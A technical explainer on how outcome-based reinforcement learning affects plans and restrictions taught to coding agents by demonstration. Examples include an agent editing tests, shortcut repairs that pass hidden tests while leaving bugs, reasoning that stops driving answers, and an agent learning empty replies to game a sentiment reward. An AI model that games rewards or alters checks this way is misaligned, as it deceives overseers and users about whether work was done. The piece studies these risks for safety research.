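# Whether plans learned from demonstrations survive outcome-based reinforcement learning

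## Training by demonstration, then by outcome

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers who want such a model to solve mathematics problems or repair software usually train it further in two stages. First the model imitates worked examples. Then it makes its own attempts, and a program rewards the ones that reach the right result. The worked examples also show the model how to work, including what order to take the steps in, how to divide the job into parts, and what to leave alone. A reward based only on the result does not depend on whether the model still works that way.

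Whether plans learned from demonstrations survive reinforcement learning matters because a developer may have taught an agent some restriction only by example, and people who supervise agents often read their written steps to judge what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the readable reasoning of current models as a safety opportunity, but a fragile one that further reinforcement learning might erode.

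Suppose an agent learns to repair bugs in a code repository from demonstrations that all follow one sequence: read the report, reproduce the failure, find the cause, edit, run the tests, finish. The demonstrations also follow a rule, "do not change the tests". The agent then practises on new bugs and earns a reward of 1 if its repair passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Real set-ups are similar. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an official evaluator runs only after the agent submits its repair. It applies some tests that failed because of the bug and others that passed before and must still pass. The system also freezes the tests that guide the repair, so that the repairing agent cannot weaken them. The agent in the example has no such barrier, so only the demonstrations teach it to leave the tests alone.

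### Imitating worked examples

The first stage is demonstration fine-tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Its raw material is a set of trajectories, each the full record of one attempt: the reasoning, the actions, what the computer returned, and the result. For every token in the demonstration, the training program computes how probable the model made that token, given everything before it. The quantity to minimise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

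loss = − average of log p(demonstrated token | everything before it)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. For agents, the loss usually counts only the tokens that the agent wrote, as in *NINJA* (2026), a recipe for agents that find the part of a codebase an issue report concerns. Tool output stays in the context, but the model does not learn to predict it.

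The formula has no term for usefulness. If the demonstrator opened the same file twice, the tokens of the second opening count as much in the loss as the tokens of the line that fixed the bug. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) measures this problem in software repair, where developers usually collect attempts by a strong "teacher" model and keep those whose repair passes the tests. With two different teachers, 7.6% and 9.3% of the attempts kept had used all 100 of their allowed steps without finishing normally, and had passed more or less by accident. 6.8% and 8.6% of the file-viewing actions returned to content the agent had already viewed. All of this became material for imitation. Developers can filter more strictly, but the loss still rewards the model for imitating every step that remains.

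### Practising against a result

In the second stage, the developer supplies problems and a verifier instead of solutions. The verifier is a program or model that determines whether an attempt earns the reward. Outcome-based reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts, rewards them based only on the final result, and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. When a program checks the result, this is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

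A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of it, on a single bug, goes as follows. The agent makes a group of attempts, say eight. (DeepSeek used 64 per question for that model, and 16 for its later reasoning model R1.) The hidden tests pass two of them, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The program then divides by the spread of the group, its standard deviation, here 0.43:

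advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits the incentive to change any token's probability much in a single round, and many recipes add a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

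Suppose that one of the two successful attempts never reproduced the failure, and that the other altered a visible test before making the correct edit. Every step in both attempts gets +1.73, including the forbidden alteration. One of the six failed attempts may have followed the demonstrated sequence exactly until a slip in the last line, and all its steps get −0.58, including the good ones. A single round proves little, since such accidents can average out over thousands of groups, but this averaging is the only way the method separates good steps from bad ones. The same is true for agents with long records as for short mathematical answers. *SWE-growth* (2026), a training scheme for software agents, gives each decision the advantage of the attempt it came from.

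Dividing by the spread gives more weight to the rarer result. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, that success gets +2.65; if seven succeed, each gets +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that this favours problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. It also reports a proposal to drop the division, though the model would then learn less from rare successes on hard problems. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round, which is why *SWE-growth* includes a task in this stage only if its attempts include both successes and failures. According to *OR Else* (2026), a variant of the method named Dr. GRPO corrects a bias that can favour ever longer responses. This bias matters when comparing step counts before and after training, because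 the method itself may lengthen attempts even when the task doesn't require it.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes both stages as adjusting the log-probability of each token by an amount scaled by a coefficient. In demonstration fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token, while in GRPO it depends on the score and can be negative. The first stage trains on a fixed set of demonstrations, and the second on the model's own current output. Demonstrations can therefore teach a step the model would never have taken, whereas a reward can only act on steps that appear in some attempt.

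### Who wrote the demonstrations

The worked examples often come from a stronger model rather than a human expert. *From Patches to Trajectories* calls imitation of long trajectories from stronger models the dominant way to train open software agents. The 3,700 fine-tuning trajectories in *SWE-Next* (2026) came from two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Tao and colleagues likewise train their test-writing agent on trajectories from a fixed stronger model before using GRPO. If such an agent reads the report before reproducing the failure, as a careful programmer would, it learned that habit from another model.

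Some models supply demonstrations for their successors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of R1, describes training first on a few thousand examples of conversational, human-like thinking, then with reinforcement learning, and then by imitation again, using about 600,000 reasoning examples sampled from the reinforcement-trained model. The company kept only correct responses and removed hard-to-read ones, such as those that mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) therefore warns that the human-like patterns in R1's reasoning may owe much to data selection and fine-tuning, and need not mean that reinforcement learning rediscovered human reasoning.

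If the teacher model has itself been through outcome-based training, tests of whether its plans survive such training in a student are harder to interpret. A plan may survive in the student because the teacher's training had already removed its fragile parts.

### Four fates of a plan

*Plan structure* here means the subgoals in an attempt, their order and size, and the restrictions the agent follows along the way. *Drift* is a change in plan structure during reinforcement learning, measured against the model as it stood after demonstration fine-tuning. The demonstrations would be the wrong baseline because imitation is never perfect. If the bug-fixing agent already skips the reproduction step in a fifth of its attempts before reinforcement learning begins, comparing it with the demonstrations would wrongly count those skips as drift.

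Four things can happen to the plan. All four can earn the same reward, so a rising success rate does not distinguish between them.

The plan may be *kept*, meaning the agent still reads, reproduces, diagnoses, edits and tests, in that order, and leaves the tests unchanged. Comparing trajectories with the demonstrated workflow can show whether this happens. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does something similar with a scoring guide for software agents. One item grades how closely an agent follows a prescribed workflow, including running tests and writing a script that reproduces the bug. A checklist like this records whether a step is present, but not whether it affected the outcome.

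Outcome-based training may *compress* a demonstrated plan into fewer valid steps. For example, an experienced agent could reproduce a bug and find its cause in a single action by writing one script that triggers the failure and prints the faulty value. An evaluator using a checklist would wrongly mark a step as missing. The evaluator needs to judge whether the short route is equivalent to the long one, which is easy only in artificial settings; software repair has no complete set of rules to check against. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a string-rewriting task in which every rule is known. If "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a", then turning "bae" directly into "a" is a legitimate contraction of two steps. A rewrite that no combination of the rules supports is spurious, even when the final answer is right.

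The third possibility is that the steps are *still there but no longer used*. The agent says it will reproduce the failure, runs a script, and then makes the same edit it would have made whatever the script printed. The transcript looks the same as one in which the agent still relies on the plan. Distinguishing the two requires changing the intermediate step and checking whether the result changes. Korbak and colleagues list this test among the measures worth developing for written reasoning, and note that a low rate of change could indicate reasoning that is more performance than computation. They also distinguish tasks on which a model needs to reason in writing from tasks on which it only tends to. On an easy bug, the reproduction step may not have influenced the edit even right after fine-tuning, so the test also has to be run on the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

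Finally, the plan may be replaced by a route that does not do the task. A *shortcut* is any route to the reward that leaves out demonstrated steps. Shortcuts can be valid, but this kind is not. Tao and colleagues give a simple example of a repair that only looks finished. A function breaks on an empty list, but the agent fixes only the case of non-empty lists and tests only that case. If the hidden tests also omit empty lists, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the bug remains. Earning the reward without doing the intended task is usually called *reward hacking*, and some reported forms look more deliberate. Neither a workflow checklist nor the training reward can expose it, so detecting it requires a check on the repair that is independent of the verifier, such as further tests or a programmer who reads the code.

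### The three views in dispute

On the first view, outcome rewards erase the structure a model learned by imitation. Korbak and colleagues argue that training on outcomes alone rewards correct outputs however the model reached them. The only pressure on the reasoning is then to help reach a correct answer, and with much more such training it may drift away from legible language. *DeepSeek-R1* hypothesised that reasoning patterns defined by humans may limit exploration, and its first model, R1-Zero, was trained without demonstration fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a similar reason for starting R1 with only a small set of demonstrations. But this concern about exploration assumes that demonstrations have lasting effects, since there would be little reason to limit them if outcome rewards reliably erased imitated habits.

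The second view holds that reinforcement learning mostly reweights what the model could already do. *DeepSeekMath* reported early evidence for this. Reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often, but it didn't improve pass@k, the share of problems the model solved at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued the case at length. It found that trained models solve more problems when k is small, but the models they started from solve more when k is large, by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts for one 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns. The paper's mathematics runs began from models without any demonstration fine-tuning, so applying its results to imitated plans is an extrapolation.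 Reweighting can also displace a demonstrated plan. If the bug-fixing agent skips the reproduction step in 5% of its attempts after imitation and in 95% after reinforcement learning, it has mostly abandoned the demonstrated plan without learning anything new.

The third view is that there is no general answer, because the result depends on the demonstrations, the verifier and the length of training. Abdulsalam and colleagues find that whether their model arrives at valid compressed procedures depends on how its earlier training had organised the elementary steps. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a badly specified reward as one reason an overseer can no longer tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains in monitorability during reinforcement learning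 often stopped or reversed with extended training.

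## Which demonstrated steps an outcome reward strengthens, weakens or ignores

An outcome reward scores a whole attempt, but for GRPO with a pass/fail reward, Abdulsalam and colleagues calculate its effect on one kind of step.

### The push on one step

Take any feature that an attempt either has or lacks, such as reproducing the failure before editing. Suppose a group has G attempts at one bug, of which n succeed, and the feature appears in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G. Each success therefore has an advantage of √((G−n)/n), and each failure −√(n/(G−n)). Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that have the feature gives

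total push = √(n(G−n)) × [k+/n − k−/(G−n)]

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the bracket sets the direction. It is the share of successes with the feature minus the share of failures with it. For a group of eight attempts with four successes, it might look like this:

| Feature of the attempt | Successes with it (of 4) | Failures with it (of 4) | Bracket |
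|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the failure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Copies a ready-made answer | 2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Asks before changing a test | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

Over many groups, this predicts that steps that help earn the reward become more common and restrictions that reduce reward become rarer. A *reward-neutral step*, one whose presence does not change the chance of earning the reward, is not consistently strengthened or weakened, so its frequency drifts in no fixed direction. The derivation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences in token count, so Abdulsalam and colleagues present it as a directional argument, not as a model of the full training process.

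Whether a restriction lowers reward depends on the training set-up. Asking before changing a test lowers reward if nobody answers during training and the attempt stalls. A rule against editing the visible tests may have no effect on reward when hidden tests decide it, since editing the visible tests doesn't help the repair to pass the hidden ones. The same rule lowers reward substantially if the agent could otherwise edit the tests that decide its reward.

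The formula also measures how strongly a step is associated with success, which can differ from how much the step helps. Suppose the agent asks about tests mainly when it is already stuck. Asking then appears more often in failed attempts and gets a negative push, even if asking never caused a failure. Comparing attempts at the same bug removes differences in difficulty between bugs, but it does not account for whether the agent was already stuck when it asked.

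Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method than outcome-based reinforcement learning, discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate its own successes. The term k−/(G−n) then disappears, so the model is trained to imitate a pointless step in a successful attempt, however often that step also appears in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that the two methods push the model in the same direction when samples are unlimited and updates are very small, so the difference comes from training repeatedly on small groups.

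### What moves a neutral step

Length limits can make an otherwise neutral step harmful. Suppose that reproducing the failure makes no difference to the repair, but uses enough tokens that one in twenty otherwise successful attempts reaches the limit before finishing. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time without the step then succeeds 57% of the time with it, so an outcome reward slightly but consistently discourages the step. The limit can also discourage useful steps. In the rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the plain step-by-step solution to the harder problems does not fit into the 256 tokens allowed.

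Sampling noise is another cause. If 75% of attempts reproduce the failure whatever their result, the bracketed term averages zero in groups with four successes and four failures, but its standard deviation is about 0.31. A single round can easily push a useless step more than half as hard as it pushes the shortcut in the table. These random pushes go in both directions, but they accumulate in the model's parameters, and a step that becomes rare by chance has fewer chances to recover because it appears in fewer attempts.

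Shared parameters spread the effect further, because an update that makes one attempt more likely also changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, approximate the change in the log-probability of attempt i after training on attempt j as

learning rate × advantage of j × overlap between the gradients of i and j

For correct solutions to mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter model, these overlaps were much larger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. If something similar is true of coding agents, rewarding one terse attempt that skips the reproduction step would make other terse attempts more likely too.

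Training on one problem also changes the probability of strategies on other problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of this effect. When training multiplies a strategy's probability on one problem by some factor, the strategy's weight on a new problem is multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the overlap between the two problems' features. If training makes a shortcut ten times as likely on one bug, and a new bug has an overlap of 0.5 with it, the shortcut's weight on the new bug grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A demonstrated step can therefore become less likely on problems where it would have been useful, because it was useless on the training problems.

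### Three styles in competition

These pushes compound because a style that becomes more common also appears in more of the attempts used for the next update. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has three styles after demonstration fine-tuning. It follows the full demonstrated plan in 90% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those. It uses an abbreviated plan in 9.9% of attempts and succeeds in 70% of those. In the remaining 0.1%, it takes a shortcut that always earns the reward. Suppose also that there is no KL penalty and the success rates stay fixed.

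Suppose each style's share grows at a rate equal to its success rate minus the average success rate. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. The average cancels out of any comparison between two styles, which leaves

odds of shortcut to full plan = (0.001/0.9) × exp((1.0 − 0.6)t) = (1/900) × exp(0.4t)

The two are equally common when exp(0.4t) = 900, or t ≈ 17, where t is an abstract measure of training time, not a number of updates.

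| t | Full plan | Abbreviated plan | Shortcut | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 64% |
| 17 | 38.5% | 23.2% | 38.4% | 78% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 87% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 98.3% | 99% |

The abbreviated plan peaks at about 26% near t = 14, then declines because the shortcut has lifted the average above 70%, even though the abbreviated plan still succeeds more often than the full one. A sample of attempts at t = 10 would show mostly full plans and a growing number of reasonable abbreviations, with the shortcut in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

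The timing depends heavily on the growth rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the replicator equation requires natural gradient ascent, which scales updates according to how much they change the model's probabilities. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the score that determines a style's probability grows at a rate equal to the style's share times its advantage over the average, so rare styles start very slowly. For the three styles here, ordinary gradient ascent first raises the abbreviated plan's share above 99%, and the shortcut overtakes it only at a t of roughly 15,000. The shortcut eventually dominates under both rules, but a real training run might stop long before then. Both rules suit a model that stores one adjustable score per style, a set-up that *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyses for reasoning patterns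 with fixed success rates, but neither describes a large neural network exactly.

Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, after a short initial period, training with GRPO or either of two variants will very likely put nearly all the probability for a given problem on a single strategy. They assume that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 and that the learning rate is tiny compared with both the clipping limit and one divided by the length of an attempt. They define a strategy by how attempts respond to updates, so a strategy need not match what a person would call a plan.

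Measurements show a milder change. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had a language model group the answers by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This result is compatible with the theorem, because the average counts a method used once as much as one used fifteen times, and 200 steps may be early. But it gives little reason to expect every alternative to a demonstrated plan to vanish quickly.

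### Styles that never appear

Under either growth rule, a style with a probability of exactly zero never grows. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to solutions that are possible but very unlikely. A language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability. But if it solves a problem with probability s per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is far below 1/n, this chance is close to zero, so reinforcement learning will probably have no successful attempt to reward.

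Training can readily find the shortcut if its probability is 0.1%. A group of eight attempts would contain it about 0.8% of the time, so a thousand groups would supply about eight examples. At one in a billion, it would almost certainly never appear. Demonstrations that make a violation this rare can therefore protect a restriction even if breaking it would increase the reward. The protection is weaker when the violation consists of ordinary actions, since training can raise the probability of each one separately. In the rewriting experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues, reinforcement learning combined steps the model could already perform into solutions that had not appeared in 1,024 attempts.

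Wu and colleagues also compared which questions models could solve before and after reinforcement learning, giving most models at least a thousand attempts per question. After training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 new questions but failed 175 it had solved before. In a separate comparison, they trained one base model on the same mathematics dataset by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Imitation maintained or widened the range of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. These counts are only indirect evidence about plans, because a model may keep its plan and still fail a question it used to solve, or reach the same answer with a different plan.

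### When outcome rewards produce step-by-step work

Rewarding the result can also teach a model to work in orderly steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves this for a small puzzle. The input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them, and the model must name the last point of that chain. The direct method is to follow the links one at a time. Some inefficient methods also earn almost the full reward, such as a walk that mostly steps backwards but eventually reaches the correct end.

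Training nevertheless converges on the direct method, because the model risks jumping to a distant point or to the other chain, after which its final answer is no better than a coin flip. Longer walks allow more chances for such a jump, so wasted steps lower the expected reward. The proof assumes that the model switches chains at a non-negligible rate when training begins. Training would do little to change a wasteful plan that carried no such risk.

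The result also depends on where in the chain the training examples start. If a share c of them starts close to the end, the chance of a wrong step falls below ε within a time proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chain. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This fits the push formula, because on a long chain nearly every early attempt includes a jump and ends in a coin flip, so good steps are about as common in failures as in successes.

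Ran-Milo and colleagues also assume a single-layer linear Transformer in which only one matrix learns, exact gradients, and an initial preference for stepping forwards over stepping backwards. The theorem restricts the mix of easy and hard examples too, a restriction they consider a by-product of the proof. Their experiments suggest that easy examples matter more generally. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. Accuracy on the hardest problems was 52.9% after training on those alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of all levels. On a version in which the relevant variables formed a single chain, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain backwards and then calculated forwards. No one had demonstrated that procedure for the task. So when a model has a plan after reinforcement learning, the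 reward may have produced it independently of the demonstrations.

### Which of several valid plans remain

Cheng and colleagues study problems that several plans can solve. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy and then uses it to produce an answer. Each problem has a set of valid strategies, and the features of different training problems do not overlap. They prove that reinforcement learning with a vanishingly small KL penalty keeps every strategy that is valid for a training problem, in the same proportions as before. Imitation continued to convergence keeps only the strategies that appeared in the demonstrations.

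Under this theorem, the full and abbreviated plans keep their ratio of about nine to one if both are valid. In the three-style calculation, the abbreviated plan outgrows the full one because it succeeds more often. Cheng and colleagues let the answering stage learn as well, until all valid strategies succeed equally often, so the abbreviated plan has no lasting advantage. They add that without any penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, which here would be the full plan. So whether a demonstrated plan outlasts a valid rival may depend on whether reinforcement learning removes the difference in their success rates.

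Cheng and colleagues specify the valid strategies in advance, but in real training with an outcome reward, any shortcut that reliably earns the reward counts as valid.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study imitation followed by reinforcement learning in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a network. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each point is an arrangement of the blocks, each link is a legal move, and a plan is a path from the first arrangement to the desired one. They assume that the model's next move depends only on its current position and its target. Under that assumption, optimal imitation reproduces the frequencies of moves in the demonstrations. Basic policy gradient training, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, is then equivalent at each step to imitating the model's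 own correct paths.

They also prove that once every wrong move has a probability of zero, the model's choice among the correct moves becomes, on average, no more even and usually less even. In their experiment with a network of 100 points, a small Transformer first imitated ten random paths for each training pair of start and target. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 100% training accuracy, and it eventually produced only one path per pair, even though all of the correct paths earned the same reward. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as its paths became less varied.

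GRPO should behave somewhat differently once every attempt in a group succeeds, because it learns nothing from such a group, whereas the basic method keeps reinforcing whichever correct paths it samples. While some attempts still fail, noise can remove valid alternatives under GRPO too. Wang and colleagues show that a KL penalty preserves more of the original variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat.

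### Whether useless steps persist

The "vestigial reasoning" argument is one explanation of how steps can remain in the text after they have stopped contributing. Early in training, a written step may be associated with success and become more common. The model may later learn to reach the answer without it. The step then no longer affects the reward, so there is no pressure to remove it and it stays in the transcript.

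The push formula supports only part of this. It contains no consistent pressure against a neutral step, but it contains nothing that would preserve the step either. A length limit, or any risk that the extra step adds, would gradually make the step less likely, and noise could make it more or less likely.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short after each token, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly changed, the answer did not depend on the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks. The measured dependence fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, close to none. They also measured how well the reasoning alone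 supports an answer. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

So models keep writing reasoning they do not need, but much of it may never have been needed, in which case it is not a vestige. Tasks where the answer depended little on the reasoning at the start of training tended to show the same low dependence at the end. The models also had no demonstration stage that taught them to reason in this way. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of good reasoning examples, its answers came to depend more on its reasoning during later reinforcement learning.

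The unneeded reasoning also lost detail. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy improved while the written work often shrank to a general outline or a partial restatement of the operations, without the intermediate results.

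## Whether staying close to the starting policy preserves its plans

The three-style calculation left out the KL penalty for diverging from a frozen earlier model, known as the reference policy. The reference is often the model produced by fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the penalty may help preserve a demonstrated plan. How well it does so depends on how much a change of plan increases the penalty, and that increase can be small.

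### The best policy under a penalty

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reference policy gives an option probability q and the trained policy gives it probability p, then

KL divergence = sum over all options of p × log(p/q)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an option to which the reference policy gave 0.1% has moved log(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats. Taking an option to which the reference policy gave zero would cost an infinite amount. Training under the penalty aims for the highest value of

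expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot raise this value. That requires reward − β × log(p/q) to be the same for every option, and solving for p gives

p = q × exp(expected reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use this standard formula for whole responses. It also applies to the bug-fixing agent's choice of style, if each style's success is a matter of chance outside the model's control. The agent can then choose a style but cannot make it work more often. With success rates of 60%, 70% and 100%, the best policies are:

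| β | Full plan | Abbreviated plan | Shortcut | Distance from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |

The last two rows match the unpenalised run at t = 10 and t = 20, because 1/β replaces training time in the formula. So the penalty stops training at a point on the same path determined by β.

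If two plans earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so they keep their imitated proportions. This agrees with the theorem of Cheng and colleagues about valid strategies under a very small penalty. The penalty therefore preserves reward-neutral habits, which would otherwise drift with sampling noise. For a habit that lowers reward, the outcome is sensitive to β. The shortcut and the full plan are equally common at a β of about 0.059, so halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 puts the shortcut in the majority.

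GRPO makes β harder to choose because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. At the agent's initial success rate of 61%, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a β of 0.1 initially has roughly the effect that 0.05 would have without the division.

Demonstrations that make the shortcut rarer also help. If its starting probability were one in a million, its share at β = 0.05 would be about 0.2%. But lowering β to 0.029 would again make the shortcut as likely as the full plan, so cutting the penalty by a little less than half cancels the effect of a thousandfold drop in the shortcut's starting probability.

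### When the reference policy is an imitation

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the reference policy while moving far from the demonstrators, because the reference policy only imitates them. Suppose the programmers who wrote the demonstrations never edit the tests, but the model that imitates them does so in one attempt in a thousand. The programmers' behaviour is still very close to the model's. An agent that also edits the tests once in a thousand attempts is at zero distance from the model, but its distance from the programmers is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

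A careful imitator will leave gaps like this because, in a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, it doesn't know enough to rule out everything the demonstrator would refuse to do. Cohen and colleagues state this precisely in a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more.

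Any program that fits the demonstrations can be extended with an instruction to start pursuing the reward once some unprecedented event occurs. The two programs make identical predictions until then, so more demonstrations can't change their relative weights. The extended program has less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the extended program has at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Since the same instruction can be added to every program, the imitator assigns at least that fraction of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour after the event. The agent can therefore adopt this behaviour with only a limited, one-time penalty for departing from the imitator.

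A policy can adopt a simple behaviour without moving far from the starting policy, because the bound on the divergence depends on the length of the code needed to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant. "Get as much reward as possible" is a short instruction, however elaborate the resulting actions are. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly.

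The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists close to the starting policy, but not that training will find it. No one can run the ideal imitator, and it is unknown how closely real language models resemble it. The theorem also concerns new situations. If the agent has seen a rule followed in thousands of ordinary repositories, staying close to the starting policy protects that rule better in such repositories than in one with, say, an unfamiliar testing tool.

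### Total distance and distance per token

The divergence from the reference policy in the theorem is a total over everything the agent does. Developers often look at the average per token instead, which can hide a change of plan. Moving the bug-fixing agent to the 64.6% shortcut mixture adds 3.96 nats of divergence per attempt, or an average of 0.0004 nats per token if an attempt has 10,000 tokens. Nearly all of the divergence comes at the few tokens where the agent commits to the shortcut. After that, the reference policy would continue in much the same way, so later tokens add almost nothing.

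Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines without any fine-tuning and also served as the reference policy. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and was rewarded according to a second model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. With the usual fixed penalty for diverging from the reference policy, the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy or, if the penalty was stronger, never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

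With 20 nats of divergence from the starting policy, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. Most of this divergence occurred in the first few turns. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy with moderate success.

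A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to adopting behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the average distance per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

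GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model's to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. Under the theorem, the agent's behaviour should be simple because it earns the most reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not why silence is simple. They did only seven training runs and discarded one in which the agent had learned too little. The reference policy had learned from general text, not from demonstrations of this task.

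They propose a more pessimistic imitator, though no practical version exists. It considers all the explanations of the demonstrations that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible explanation is that the programmers never edit tests, editing them gets probability zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrator.

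### Evidence that reinforcement learning moves models less

Two sets of experiments, however, found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than further imitation does, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained one group of models by imitation and another by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They also measured performance on unrelated tasks, such as common-sense questions and programming for the language model. They tried dozens of training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the unrelated tasks. As the models learned the new task, their performance on the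 unrelated tasks stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with imitation.

Models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this most closely with a small network trained to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. A curve based on distance alone explained 96% of the variation in the network's forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. When they calculated the set of correct labels closest to the small network's existing outputs and trained it to imitate those, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning.

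They attribute this to reinforcement learning being *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on its own current attempts. They tested this on the science questions with two on-policy methods and two methods that used outside examples. In each pair, one method learned only from right answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. Both on-policy methods moved the model less from its starting policy than the other two did, whether or not they used wrong answers.

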